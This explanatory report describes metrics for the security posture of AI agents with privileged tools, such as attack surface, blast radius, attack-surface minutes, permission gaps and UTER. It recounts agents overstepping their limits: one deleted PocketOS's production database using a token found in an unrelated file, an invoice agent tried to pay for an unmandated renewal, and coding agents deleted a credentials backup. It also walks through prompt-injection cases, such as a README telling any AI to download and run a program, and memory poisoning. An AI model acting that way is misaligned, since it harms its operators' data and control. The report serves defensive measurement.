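# Security posture metrics for AI agents with privileged tool access

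## What security posture means for an agent with privileged tools

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. A tool is any function that outside software performs at the model's request, such as querying a database, editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. A tool is privileged if it can read sensitive data, change or delete data, spend money, alter access rights or act on outside parties. The security posture of an agent with privileged tools is the set of conditions, in place before any incident, that determines what can go wrong and how well its operators can contain it. Security posture metrics quantify these conditions so that an organisation can compare two agents, or the same agent before and after it gets a new tool.

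The field is young and has no settled vocabulary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked developers and researchers how they assess the security of a particular agent and how much progress has been made in undoing agents' unwanted actions. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among the commenters that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Researchers have also proposed their own sets of metrics, which only partly overlap. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives five, and Dehghantanha (2026) defines eight in *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents.

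### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, often called scaffolding or a harness, which describes the available tools to the model and passes on its requests. Suppose a user asks to correct a customer's address. The model reads the request together with a list of tools and their arguments, then writes a structured call, such as the name of an update tool with a customer number and the new address. The host program executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Dehghantanha describes this process as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the state, which runs until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

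A model's choice of a tool call does not make the call permissible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surrounding system must still establish who is acting, decide whether policy allows the action, and enforce the decision. If the host program executes whatever the model proposes, the only remaining check is the credential sent with the call.

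A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of a right to act. It may belong to the user, the organisation that runs the agent, or the agent itself, and its type determines what the service can verify. A static key works for anyone who holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. A delegated token lets one program act on a person's account in another. It carries scopes, such as permission to send email, but an ordinary scope does not specify the recipient or the task. A workload identity proves which running program is calling, but not on whose behalf. Surapani and colleagues connect these gaps to an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its authority for somebody who has none.

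An agent can act beyond what people authorised even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the task of entering into one. The payment may therefore be within the agent's effective authority but outside its mandate. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause, given its combined tools, credentials, network reach and enforced limits. The mandate is what people authorised it to accomplish, as shown in their instructions, tickets and policies.

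A deletion in April 2026 had the same structure and a much worse outcome. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. On April 24, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the production database and its backups with a single call, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In the founder's account, reported in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created that token to add and remove web domains, and the founder did not know that it could also delete storage volumes. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, confirms that the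 token covered the entire account. Railway's API ran the deletion as it would have run one from a deployment script. Railway later recovered the data.

### Posture, detection and incident

In ordinary computer security, posture describes an organisation. NIST's glossary defines *security posture* as the security status of an enterprise's networks, information and systems, given its resources (people, hardware, software, policies) and its capabilities to manage its defence and "to react as the situation changes". Posture therefore includes the ability to respond. Applied to a single agent, the definition covers its permissions and network rules, and also whether anyone would notice trouble and could switch the agent off.

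*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. For an incident, it uses the definition in US law, which is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy. The policy part of this definition matters for agents because an agent can do damage with a valid credential, without bypassing any access controls. OpenAI defines an agent incident by its result, as a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect, so near misses count.

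Detection lies between the two. It means finding and analysing possible attacks and failures, so it depends on there being signs of them. At PocketOS, the over-powerful token was part of the posture even while it lay unused in its file. Nothing had yet happened that would trigger an alert, but an inventory of credentials and their scopes would have revealed the token. A lack of alerts and incidents is therefore weak evidence of good posture.

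### What carries over from ordinary security measurement

Security teams already measure parts of security posture. Vulnerability severity scores rate a software flaw by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm would follow. Attack-surface measures count the points where an outsider can send something into a system or get something out. Mean time to respond is the average time a team took to act on past incidents. These measures remain useful for agents, which run on ordinary software with ordinary flaws, but they are less suited to risks that depend on the model's choices.

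Surapani and colleagues compare agents with service accounts, the logins that programs use. A service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, whereas an agent chooses among tools at runtime and lets their outputs influence its next choice. Abdelwahab, writing from the provider's side, observes that the link between task and action is looser for agents than for human users. Severity scores for software flaws capture little of this risk, because an agent can do damage without anyone exploiting a flaw. The deletion of the PocketOS database, for example, required only a valid token and an unwise choice.

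Another difference is that an agent can do damage faster than people can respond. The PocketOS founder said the deletion took nine seconds. He notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but was far too late to prevent the damage. Operators can learn little from an average response time unless they compare it with how quickly the agent can do damage.

The same permissions can also produce different effects. A deployment script that held the PocketOS token would have deleted a volume only if somebody had written that command into it. An agent could perform any operation the token allows, depending on the model, the wording of the task and whatever the agent has just read. Dehghantanha notes that outputs vary from run to run even when all of these are fixed, so he recommends several trials of each test case. Switching to another model changes how likely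 each operation is, even though the permission settings stay the same.

### Exposure, damage potential and recovery

Exposure, one of three categories of proposed measures, covers the channels through which untrusted content can reach the agent and how long they stay open. An agent that reads public web pages all day is more exposed than one that reads a single internal table once a night.

Damage potential, often called blast radius in the literature, is the largest harm the agent could cause within its effective authority before someone or something stops it. Sources define that stopping point differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorisation decision, and adds that a warning in the prompt does not reduce them. OpenAI defines the effective blast radius as the harm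 still possible after enforced controls, and the maximum completed effect as the most consequential outcome before another independent decision. The definitions give similar answers for a single large action but differ when an agent repeats a small permitted action for an hour. The repetition requires no new authorisation decision, and the damage continues until a responder arrives or the agent reaches a hard limit, so the calculation has to include time.

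Recovery has several components. Reversibility is whether an action's effects can be undone, by whom, with how much money and effort, and within what period. Containment time runs from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm. Recovery time runs from containment until the operators have verified that the affected systems are back in an acceptable state. An agent can score well on one component and badly on another. For example, an operator may cut off an agent within seconds of it sending a harmful email, but the email may be impossible to retract.

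An agent can do harm even if it reads nothing hostile. NIST lists a separate risk that models no attacker has touched may still threaten systems, for example by satisfying the letter of a task in a way the people who set it did not want. Cutting exposure to hostile input to zero would not reduce that risk or the risk of plain error.

### Configuration, behaviour and prompt injection

Measures in all of these families can also be classified as configuration-based or behavioural. An analyst computes a configuration-based measure from settings, permissions, credentials and network rules, without observing the model act, and a behavioural measure from what the agent did in tests or in operation. Dehghantanha's list contains both kinds. His privilege-escalation distance is the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action on a fixed diagram of the deployment, so an analyst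 can calculate it before the agent runs. His unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent violates policy, so calculating it requires logs. Containment time is harder to classify because it is measured in a drill, but mostly depends on how quickly alerts fire, people respond and tokens expire.

Configuration-based measures take little effort to run and repeat, and they show what could happen. Measuring how often it does happen requires testing the agent's behaviour, and most such testing so far has concentrated on prompt injection. In this attack, instructions are hidden in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. (Many authors call this the indirect form and reserve "direct" for a hostile user who types the instructions in.) Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular software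 project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's introductory file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file as part of its job, mistakes the line for part of its instructions, and runs the program with its own privileges.

The attack works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and models do not reliably keep them apart. Surapani and colleagues class it as a way round authorisation, because the agent uses the user's authority to act on content from a source with no rights. For example, the permission system treats an email inbox as a resource that the agent may read, but any stranger can send text to it.

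The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacked test runs

Six successes in 200 attacked runs give an attack success rate of 3%. The denominator contains only runs in which the testers planted an attack, so the figure does not mean that 3% of everyday tasks go wrong. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that the rate requires an explicit definition of success. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* counts any unauthorised, harmful or policy-violating action, which would include a run where the injected text leads the agent to damage something the attacker had no interest in. A stricter definition counts only runs that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers must also decide whether to count a run in which the model attempted the attacker's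 action but an outside control blocked it before any harm occurred.

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* therefore pairs this rate with a utility preservation rate, the share of harmless tasks that the agent still completes with its defences running.

### An invented example

The following agent is invented, and so are all its figures. It maintains the database of an online shop.

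| Property of the invented agent | Value |
|---|---|
| Tools | 20 |
| Tools that write or act externally | 8 |
| Customer records within reach | 400,000 |
| Maximum write rate | 30 writes a minute |
| Maximum records per write | 100 |
| Workload | 2,000 tasks a month |
| First harmful action to alert | 4 minutes |
| Alert to revocation of credentials | 6 minutes |
| Revocation until cached tokens stop working | 5 minutes |
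| Containment time | 15 minutes |

The eight tools that write or act externally are all privileged. The other twelve only read, but any that return customer records are privileged too, so counting only the write tools would understate the total. At full speed, the agent can alter 30 × 100 = 3,000 records a minute. Workload matters because even if only one task in a thousand went wrong, the shop would average two such tasks a month.

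The last five minutes of containment are the easiest to overlook. Revoking the agent's credentials at minute ten prevents it from obtaining new tokens, but services may still accept tokens issued earlier. OpenAI warns of this delay and treats stopping a task and revoking its authority as separate operations, because a terminated task can leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. In the invented shop, the agent can therefore keep writing until minute fifteen, and recovery time is measured only from then.

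## Measuring exposure to untrusted input

Measures of an agent's exposure build on the attack surface, the older idea of counting the ways into and out of a program. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) turned this idea into a calculation, and *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is the journal version.

### The attack surface of ordinary software

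The calculation starts with a list of everything an attacker could use. A function that receives data from outside the program is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. A function that gets outside data from another function is an indirect entry point. The list also includes channels, such as network sockets, and untrusted data items, which are stored objects, such as files, that both the attacker and the program can use.

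Each item then gets a weight:

contribution = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

A function's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to reach it. Manadhata and colleagues tested the method on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They gave 5 points to root privilege (full control of the machine), 1 point to access without a login and 3 points to access with one. Dividing privilege by access rights, a root function open to anyone contributes 5 ÷ 1 = 5, and one that requires a login contributes 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67.

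| Mail server | Functions | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

The terms printed for Courier's functions actually add up to about 474, but the ranking stays the same. The researchers kept the three sums separate. Someone worried about an attacker gaining privileges on the machine would choose Cyrus, and someone worried about open network connections would choose Courier.

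The scores depend on the weights assigned to privilege levels and access levels, and the choice of weights is subjective. Two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, had nearly equal numbers of entry and exit points. With a gap of 2 between successive privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, the order reversed, and ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. A ranking that changes with the weights reflects the scoring scheme more than the software. The ranking of two mail servers was more stable. Courier had 239 entry and exit points and Cyrus had 147, and Courier had the larger function score under almost any weights.

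The score also does not estimate how many flaws the code contains. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* summarises the theory's finding that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. This finding does not establish how many of those attacks would succeed.

### What counts as an entry point for an agent

For an agent, an entry point is any part of the host program that passes outside text to the model. The table applies the older definitions to the main channels.

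| Channel | How text reaches the model | Who could plant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A browsing or search tool returns them | Anyone who can publish or comment on the page |
| Email | An inbox tool returns messages | Anyone who knows the address |
| Documents | A file tool or search index returns passages | Anyone who can upload or edit a file |
| Tool descriptions | The host program lists them for the model | The tool's maker, or someone who tampers with an update |
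| Stored memory | The host program reloads notes from earlier tasks | Anyone whose text influenced an earlier task |
| Other agents' messages | Another agent delegates work or returns a result | Anyone whose text influenced that agent |

The last two rows are indirect entry points. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note based on it, and act on that note on Thursday during a task that involves no web access. Dehghantanha notes that injected prompt content lasts for a session, whereas poisoned memory or a poisoned search index stays until somebody cleans it. AWS's *Securing Multi Agent Agentic AI Systems* adds that shared memory and delegation between agents create attack surfaces that single agents lack. Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace indirect entry points automatically, and they acknowledge that their totals are too low as a result.

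The ratio of damage potential to effort needs adjusting for agents. Effort still varies by channel, since any stranger can send an email but needs an account to edit an internal document. Damage potential varies much less. A function in a mail server runs with a particular privilege, but an agent's channels all feed the same stream of text, so text from any channel can influence any tool call. Unless the host program withdraws some tools once the agent has read untrusted text, every channel has the same damage potential, and the ranking of channels depends only on effort.

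An inventory of input channels has to cover more than the obvious ones, such as web pages and email. The hypothetical shop agent may never open either, but it maintains a database of 400,000 records in which customers have typed their own names, addresses and delivery notes. Any of those records could contain text written by a stranger.

### A formula from the OpenClaw study

OpenClaw is an agent system that people run on their own machines, where it can execute commands and use other services. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, define its attack surface as a sum over *n* points of exposure, such as network ports and the interface for installing plugins:

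A = Σ Pᵢ × Iᵢ × γᵢ × λᵢ

- P is the probability that an attack on that point succeeds, estimated from repeated trials with a given attacker.
- I is impact, the fraction of the system's resources, credentials and other objects that a successful attacker could reach.
- γ (gamma) is privilege amplification, the system's privilege after the attack divided by its privilege before.
- λ (lambda) is persistence, the expected time for which the point stays exploitable.

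The paper scales every component to lie between 0 and 1, so A cannot exceed *n*. This scaling does not suit γ, a ratio that equals 1 when an attack gains no privilege and rises above 1 with any gain. The paper gives no rule for converting it. If an analyst capped γ at 1, an attack that gained nothing would score the same as one that took over the machine. Persistence also needs a conversion, because somebody has to decide how many days count as 1.

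Multiplying probability by impact is sound because it gives an expected loss. Also multiplying by γ is harder to justify, because added privilege matters mainly through what it lets the attacker reach, which the impact term I already includes. Multiplying by duration makes sense if attacks arrive at a steady rate, because the expected number of successes is then attempts per day × days × probability of success per attempt. But the formula has no term for attempts per day, so a flaw that attackers try hourly gets the same score as an otherwise identical one they try once a year.

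Expected losses can be added, even when the attacks are related, as long as the losses do not overlap. In the invented shop, two channels that could each leak the same 400,000 records would count as 800,000. Probabilities cannot be added in this way, as the study's own experiment shows. A single agent was compromised in 24% of trials. Jamshidi and colleagues then ran several agents together under a rule that executed an action if any one of them proposed it. Adding the probabilities for seven agents would give 168%. The appropriate formula for independent agents is

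1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which gives 1 − 0.76⁷, or 85%. The observed rate was 86%.

It is doubtful that the agents fail independently, because the same planted text can mislead several of them at once. The researchers also tested a rule that required at least half of the agents to agree, and reported a compromise rate of 48% with seven agents. If seven agents each failed independently 24% of the time, at least half would fail together in only about 6% of trials. The independence model therefore does not fit both results, and its close match under the first rule is weak evidence that agents fail independently.

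Jamshidi and colleagues then put A itself into the formula for combined probabilities, which works only for values up to 1. If two agents each had A = 2, the result would be 1 − (−1 × −1) = 0, or no exposure at all. For OpenClaw, they report the entropy of A but not its value. Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the points of exposure, and it rose from 0.42 in normal use to 0.71 under prompt injection. It can help a team decide between fixing one weak point and defending many, but it does not measure the amount of exposure, because halving every term in the sum would leave it unchanged.

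### Three capabilities in one agent

A much simpler check is whether a single agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. AWS's *Agentic security* warns about this combination. The warning comes from guidance that AWS wrote with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. An attacker can steal data from such an agent by planting instructions in the untrusted content that direct it to read the sensitive data and send it out.

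The check has a yes-or-no result:

route for data theft = private data AND untrusted content AND outside communication

Adding one channel can increase risk more than adding many others. Suppose an agent can read payroll records and send email, but receives text only from a trusted internal system. Connecting it to a public support inbox gives attackers a way to send it instructions, which could lead it to email those records to them. Adding ten public websites to an agent that already browses the web gives attackers more places to plant text, but doesn't make a new kind of attack possible. An exposure score that adds a fixed weight for each channel would nevertheless rise more for the ten websites than for the inbox.

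Analysts can easily overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. Manadhata and colleagues define a function that passes data to an outside system as an exit point, even if its main purpose is to fetch something. A web search tool is therefore both an entry point and an exit point, and its queries can carry private data. The invented shop's agent already combines customer records with customer-written text, so it fails the check if any of its 20 tools can send data outside the company.

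Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, which reports on the same guidance, concludes that most of the risk disappears if no single component holds all three capabilities. That depends on what the components can pass to each other. If one agent reads public web pages and sends summaries to another that can access private data and send email, the pair has all three capabilities even though neither agent does alone. The check should cover every group of agents that exchange messages or share memory.

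It also covers only theft. An agent with untrusted input and a delete command can destroy data without any outgoing channel.

### Exposure as a length of time

The AWS and SANS guidance proposes a measure called attack surface minutes, the time for which a vulnerability remains exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security traces the idea to dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside a system before someone notices. Written as a formula, the definition is

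attack surface minutes = time of containment − time the vulnerability became exploitable

Unlike containment time, exposure time can run for weeks without any harmful action. The result depends heavily on when counting starts. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the user's access token and run commands on the user's machine. The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released in late January 2026, and the flaw became public on February 3. Suppose an owner installed the fix on February 10. Counting from publication gives 7 × 1,440 = 10,080 minutes, while counting from January 29, the date in the version number, gives 17,280. Both figures are too low under the definition, because every earlier version had the flaw and an attacker could have found and used it before the fix.

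Minutes of exposure are more informative when reported with the agent's workload. If the invented shop agent had a flaw of this kind for seven days, it would carry out about 2,000 × 7 ÷ 30 = 467 tasks, while an agent that runs one task a night would carry out seven. The measure suits flaws and mistaken settings that somebody can fix, but not a support inbox, which has to stay open to strangers for as long as the company wants their messages.

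For many installations of the same software, the corresponding measure is the patch half-life, the time it takes for half of the vulnerable copies to be fixed. If owners install fixes at a constant rate, then

share still vulnerable after t days = (1/2)^(t ÷ half-life)

Qualys' *Internet Explorer Half-life 2013* (2014) reported an average half-life of 30 days in 2009 and 17 days for Internet Explorer in 2013, based on the company's vulnerability scans. With a 17-day half-life, 29% of copies are still vulnerable after 30 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half-Life* reports 159 days for all kinds of vulnerabilities at more than 500 firms, which would leave 88% open after 30 days. Neither figure is a benchmark for agents, because a widely used browser and all of a firm's software are very different populations.

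The constant rate is also a simplification. Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* found that organisations closed half of their vulnerabilities in the first month, followed by a long tail. The formula would leave only 6% open after four months, but the long tail means more remain. Averages of completed repairs are even worse because they omit unrepaired findings. Cobalt's *Half Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* reports that 52% of the findings from penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) go unrepaired. If the other 48% took ten days each, the mean repair time would be ten days even though most of the problems remained. There would also be no half-life, because the open share would never fall to half. A curve of the share still open over time avoids both problems.

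### The agents nobody has counted

All of these figures describe only the agents that somebody has found. The missing quantity is inventory coverage:

inventory coverage = agents discovered ÷ agents deployed

Suppose an organisation has 100 vulnerable agents but knows about only 80 of them. When it has fixed 40, its records will show that it has reached the half-life, but 60 of the 100 will still be vulnerable. Even after it fixes all 80, the other 20 will keep accumulating attack surface minutes that don't appear in any report. Keeping an inventory of agents is already a large task. SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations ran agents that need their own credentials.

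Public counts of OpenClaw instances show how uncertain the denominator can be. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the scanning company Censys identified 21,639 exposed instances on January 31, 2026. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that SecurityScorecard found control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and 12,812 instances on which an attacker could run code remotely. Those 12,812 instances equal 45% of the addresses, but at most 32% of the more than 40,000 agents in the headline. Such scans also miss instances that are not reachable from the internet, which the token flaw affected too because the user's own browser made the connection.

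An organisation can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two independent searches. If it finds 60 agents in network logs, 50 in credential records, and 40 in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. The searches found 70 different agents between them, so coverage is about 93%. The coverage figure will be too high if both searches tend to miss the same agents, such as those that employees run on personal accounts.

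An inventory of agents needs to record each agent's owner and purpose. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* describes a scenario in which an employee connects an agent to a company's spending software and later leaves. The agent keeps its access and can still read suppliers' bank details and contract terms. No alert fires, because the token is valid and every request is within its permissions.

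## Measuring excess permissions

An agent can stay within its permissions and still have far more access than its work requires. Under the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security, a program should have only the access its task requires. To measure how far an agent departs from this rule, an analyst has to keep four sets apart:

- Permissions granted are those that somebody has configured for the agent, such as its tools and the scopes of its tokens.
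- Effective authority is everything the agent can actually cause.
- Permissions used are those that appear in the agent's logs over some period.
- Permissions needed are those without which the agent could not complete its tasks.

The permission gap is whatever remains of effective authority after removing the permissions needed:

permission gap = effective authority − permissions needed

An agent's effective authority rarely matches the list of permissions it was granted. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe it as broader than an entry in an access-management system but narrower than the tools' full advertised capabilities. An agent may gain authority by finding credentials that nobody meant to give it, as the PocketOS agent did, while a reliable block outside the agent removes an operation from its reach. To estimate effective authority, an analyst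 lists what each tool can do, adds whatever the credentials within the agent's reach allow, repeats this for every system those credentials open, and then removes the operations that enforced rules block. The list may still be incomplete. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that effective authority is hard to enumerate when agents discover new tools and credentials while running or delegate work to other agents.

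Needing a permission is also different from having a mandate to use it, as in the case of OpenAI's invoice agent. Salomon and colleagues note that the evidence for a mandate may support a given effect, contradict it or leave its status unknown. They send unknown cases to review rather than automatically treating them as violations. If a metric counted every unknown case as a violation, its results would depend partly on how thoroughly people write their tickets.

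### Unused permissions

Of the four sets, permissions used are the easiest to measure, because logs record them. The usual metric is

unused share = permissions granted but not used ÷ permissions granted

In the past 90 days, the invented shop's agent used 9 of its 20 tools, including 2 of the 8 that write or act externally.

| Tools of the invented agent | Granted | Used in 90 days | Unused share |
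|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 12 | 7 | 42% |
| Write or act externally | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| All | 20 | 9 | 55% |

The overall figure of 55% understates the problem, because the idle tools are concentrated among those that can change something.

The unused share also depends on how finely the tools are divided. If the shop replaced its eight write tools with a single tool that runs any database command, the agent would have 13 tools and use 8. The unused share would fall to 38% overall and to zero for write tools, even though the agent could do at least as much damage as before. Counting the operations each tool allows avoids this problem but takes more work.

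An unused permission may still be necessary. A tool that restores a damaged table should sit idle most of the time, and a tool for an annual clean-up of expired accounts would show no use in about three-quarters of 90-day windows. A longer window includes more of these rare tasks but also leaves unused permissions in place for longer.

An agent may also use a permission that its task doesn't require. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was a backup of credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. The logs would record the permission to delete the backup as used, although the task only required deleting the two rubbish files.

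### Finding out what a task needs

Evaluators can distinguish the permissions a task needs from those it only uses by removing a permission and checking whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the rule files that coding agents read to learn a project's conventions. An attacker can alter these files so that the agent asks for excessive permissions. A language model translates the rules into a formal list of permissions. The framework then removes one permission at a time and runs the task in a sandbox that blocks it. If the output passes the functional tests both with and without the permission, the framework classes that permission as unnecessary for the task.

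Removing permissions one at a time can overcount the excess when two of them are interchangeable. If an agent can save a file through either of two tools, each will look unnecessary on its own, but removing both will break the task. A single successful run without a permission is also weak evidence that the agent doesn't need it, because the agent may do the task differently next time.

Some tasks have no unique smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the permissions that authorise each operation in their services. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal sets that each sufficed, neither of which allowed everything the other did. For Google tasks built from the operations on a single type of resource, the share was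 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages do not measure how often a working agent would face such a choice.

Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is one of these tasks. Either of two permissions is sufficient:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
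| Cloud platform, read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The BigQuery permission covers fewer operations and fewer services, but the read-only permission allows fewer changes, so the size of the permission gap depends on what the analyst counts. A single privilege rating can hide this choice. Microsoft gives its highest rating, 4, to two permissions that are each enough on their own to list and create permission grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right, since choosing between broader reach and more power to make changes is a decision about risk.

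The permissions sufficient to finish a task may also depend on the model. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and system privileges, and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

### From visible tools to delegated work

Least privilege can apply at several levels, starting with the list of tools the model sees. An agent asked to summarise an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the visible tools that carry medium or high risk, and separately count those whose authorisation conditions have not yet been met. They also compute a weighted total in which a medium-risk tool scores 1 and a high-risk tool scores 4, so three high-risk tools and two medium-risk ones would score 14. An agent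 with no tools would score zero, so to detect overblocking they also measure how often the next tool the task requires is visible, and how many tasks fail because a legitimate tool never appeared.

Even when some tools are hidden, an agent can make unjustified calls with the others. A second check can examine each call when the agent makes it, but it may miss some that it should catch. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that an Anthropic classifier built to reduce manual permission prompts missed 17% of a curated set of 52 overeager actions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a call may also be permitted on evidence that has gone stale, as when someone approves deleting a record and the record then changes. Checking calls one at a time can also miss their combined effect, because a thousand permitted lookups may amount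 to a bulk export. Surapani and colleagues list the need to limit such accumulated actions among the main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents.

A call's arguments can exceed the user's request even when the tool is correct. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) distinguishes permission to use a transfer function from permission to transfer $100 to Bob. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50. An agent that submits 2350 has called the correct tool with a harmful argument. An analyst can measure this excess as the share of calls whose arguments go beyond what the user specified.

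Tools can also return more data than the task requires. If a customer lookup returned 20 fields when an address correction required two, 90% of the returned fields would be surplus. The influence of returned data on the agent matters as well as its quantity. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that limits this influence by giving untrusted data to a separate agent with restricted privileges and passing the trusted agent a reference instead of the text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the rate of successful attacks fell to zero, and the share of tasks the agent completed securely rose from 27.84% to 55.67%. The agent still did not securely complete the other 44%, so restricting privileges in this way did not by itself make it useful.

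Surapani and colleagues argue that when an agent delegates work, authority should only narrow as it passes from the user to the main agent and on to any sub-agents. This is simple to check, because a sub-agent should have no permission that the agent above it lacks. But passing the check does not establish least privilege. If the invented shop's agent passed all 20 of its tools to a sub-agent that needed one, the sub-agent would pass, but 95% of its tools would be surplus.

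### The Unsafe Tool Exposure Rate

Zhu and Wang propose a metric for the first of these levels, the Unsafe Tool Exposure Rate (UTER):

UTER = unjustified high-risk tools visible ÷ all unjustified high-risk tools

A high-risk tool is unjustified if the user's current request gives no reason to use it. Suppose the example shop treats all eight of its write tools as high-risk, and a customer asks to correct an address, which requires one of them. If the agent can see all eight, its UTER is 7 ÷ 7 = 100%. Hiding five of the seven unjustified tools would reduce it to 2 ÷ 7 = 29%. The rate should be reported with the number of unjustified tools the agent can see, because an agent that sees 10 out of 100 has a lower UTER than one that sees two out of two, despite seeing more of them.

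Zhu and Wang tested a system that derives a short-lived certificate from each request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the resources involved and any limits. A gateway between the model and the tools uses the certificate to hide unjustified tools and then to check the arguments and expected effects of each call. Zhu and Wang first compared these controls on 12 synthetic tasks, 7 of which involved an attack or an ambiguous request.

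| Control | Unjustified high-risk tools visible, all tasks | Unsafe actions executed, out of 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 33 | 7 |
| Fixed permissions and review rules | 33 | 1 |
| Hiding tools only | 0 | 2 |
| Checking calls only | 33 | 0 |
| Hiding tools and checking calls | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and Wang report counts, not the rate. If the unfiltered list contained every tool, as the setup suggests, hiding tools cut UTER from 100% to zero. Two of the seven tasks still ended in an unsafe action because a visible tool accepted excessive arguments. Checking calls prevented every unsafe action, even though UTER stayed at its maximum. UTER therefore measures how many dangerous options the model has, while the resulting harm depends on the other controls.

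In a larger test on 176 synthetic tasks, the researchers flagged an attack or ambiguous task if an unjustified high-risk tool was visible or the system accepted an action inconsistent with the request. The certificates reduced the share of these tasks flagged from 100% to zero. But the system executed no unsafe actions even without the certificates, so they reduced exposure and the acceptance of inconsistent actions, not completed harm. The researchers also wrote the certificates for this test themselves, so the gateway received the right answer about what each task justified.

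Performance was worse when models had to write the certificates. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts (20%) but executed none. It completed none of the 108 harmless trials without human review, and produced a reviewable draft in only 36. Stricter checks on the certificates would have eliminated the unsafe drafts, according to a re-analysis of the logs, but would have cut the share of harmless trials with a usable result from 33% to 14%. In a separate test, three models correctly identified the kind of action, such as deletion, in 73–85% of tasks, but the exact resources the agent may act on in only 18–58%.

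### Can coding agents infer their own permissions?

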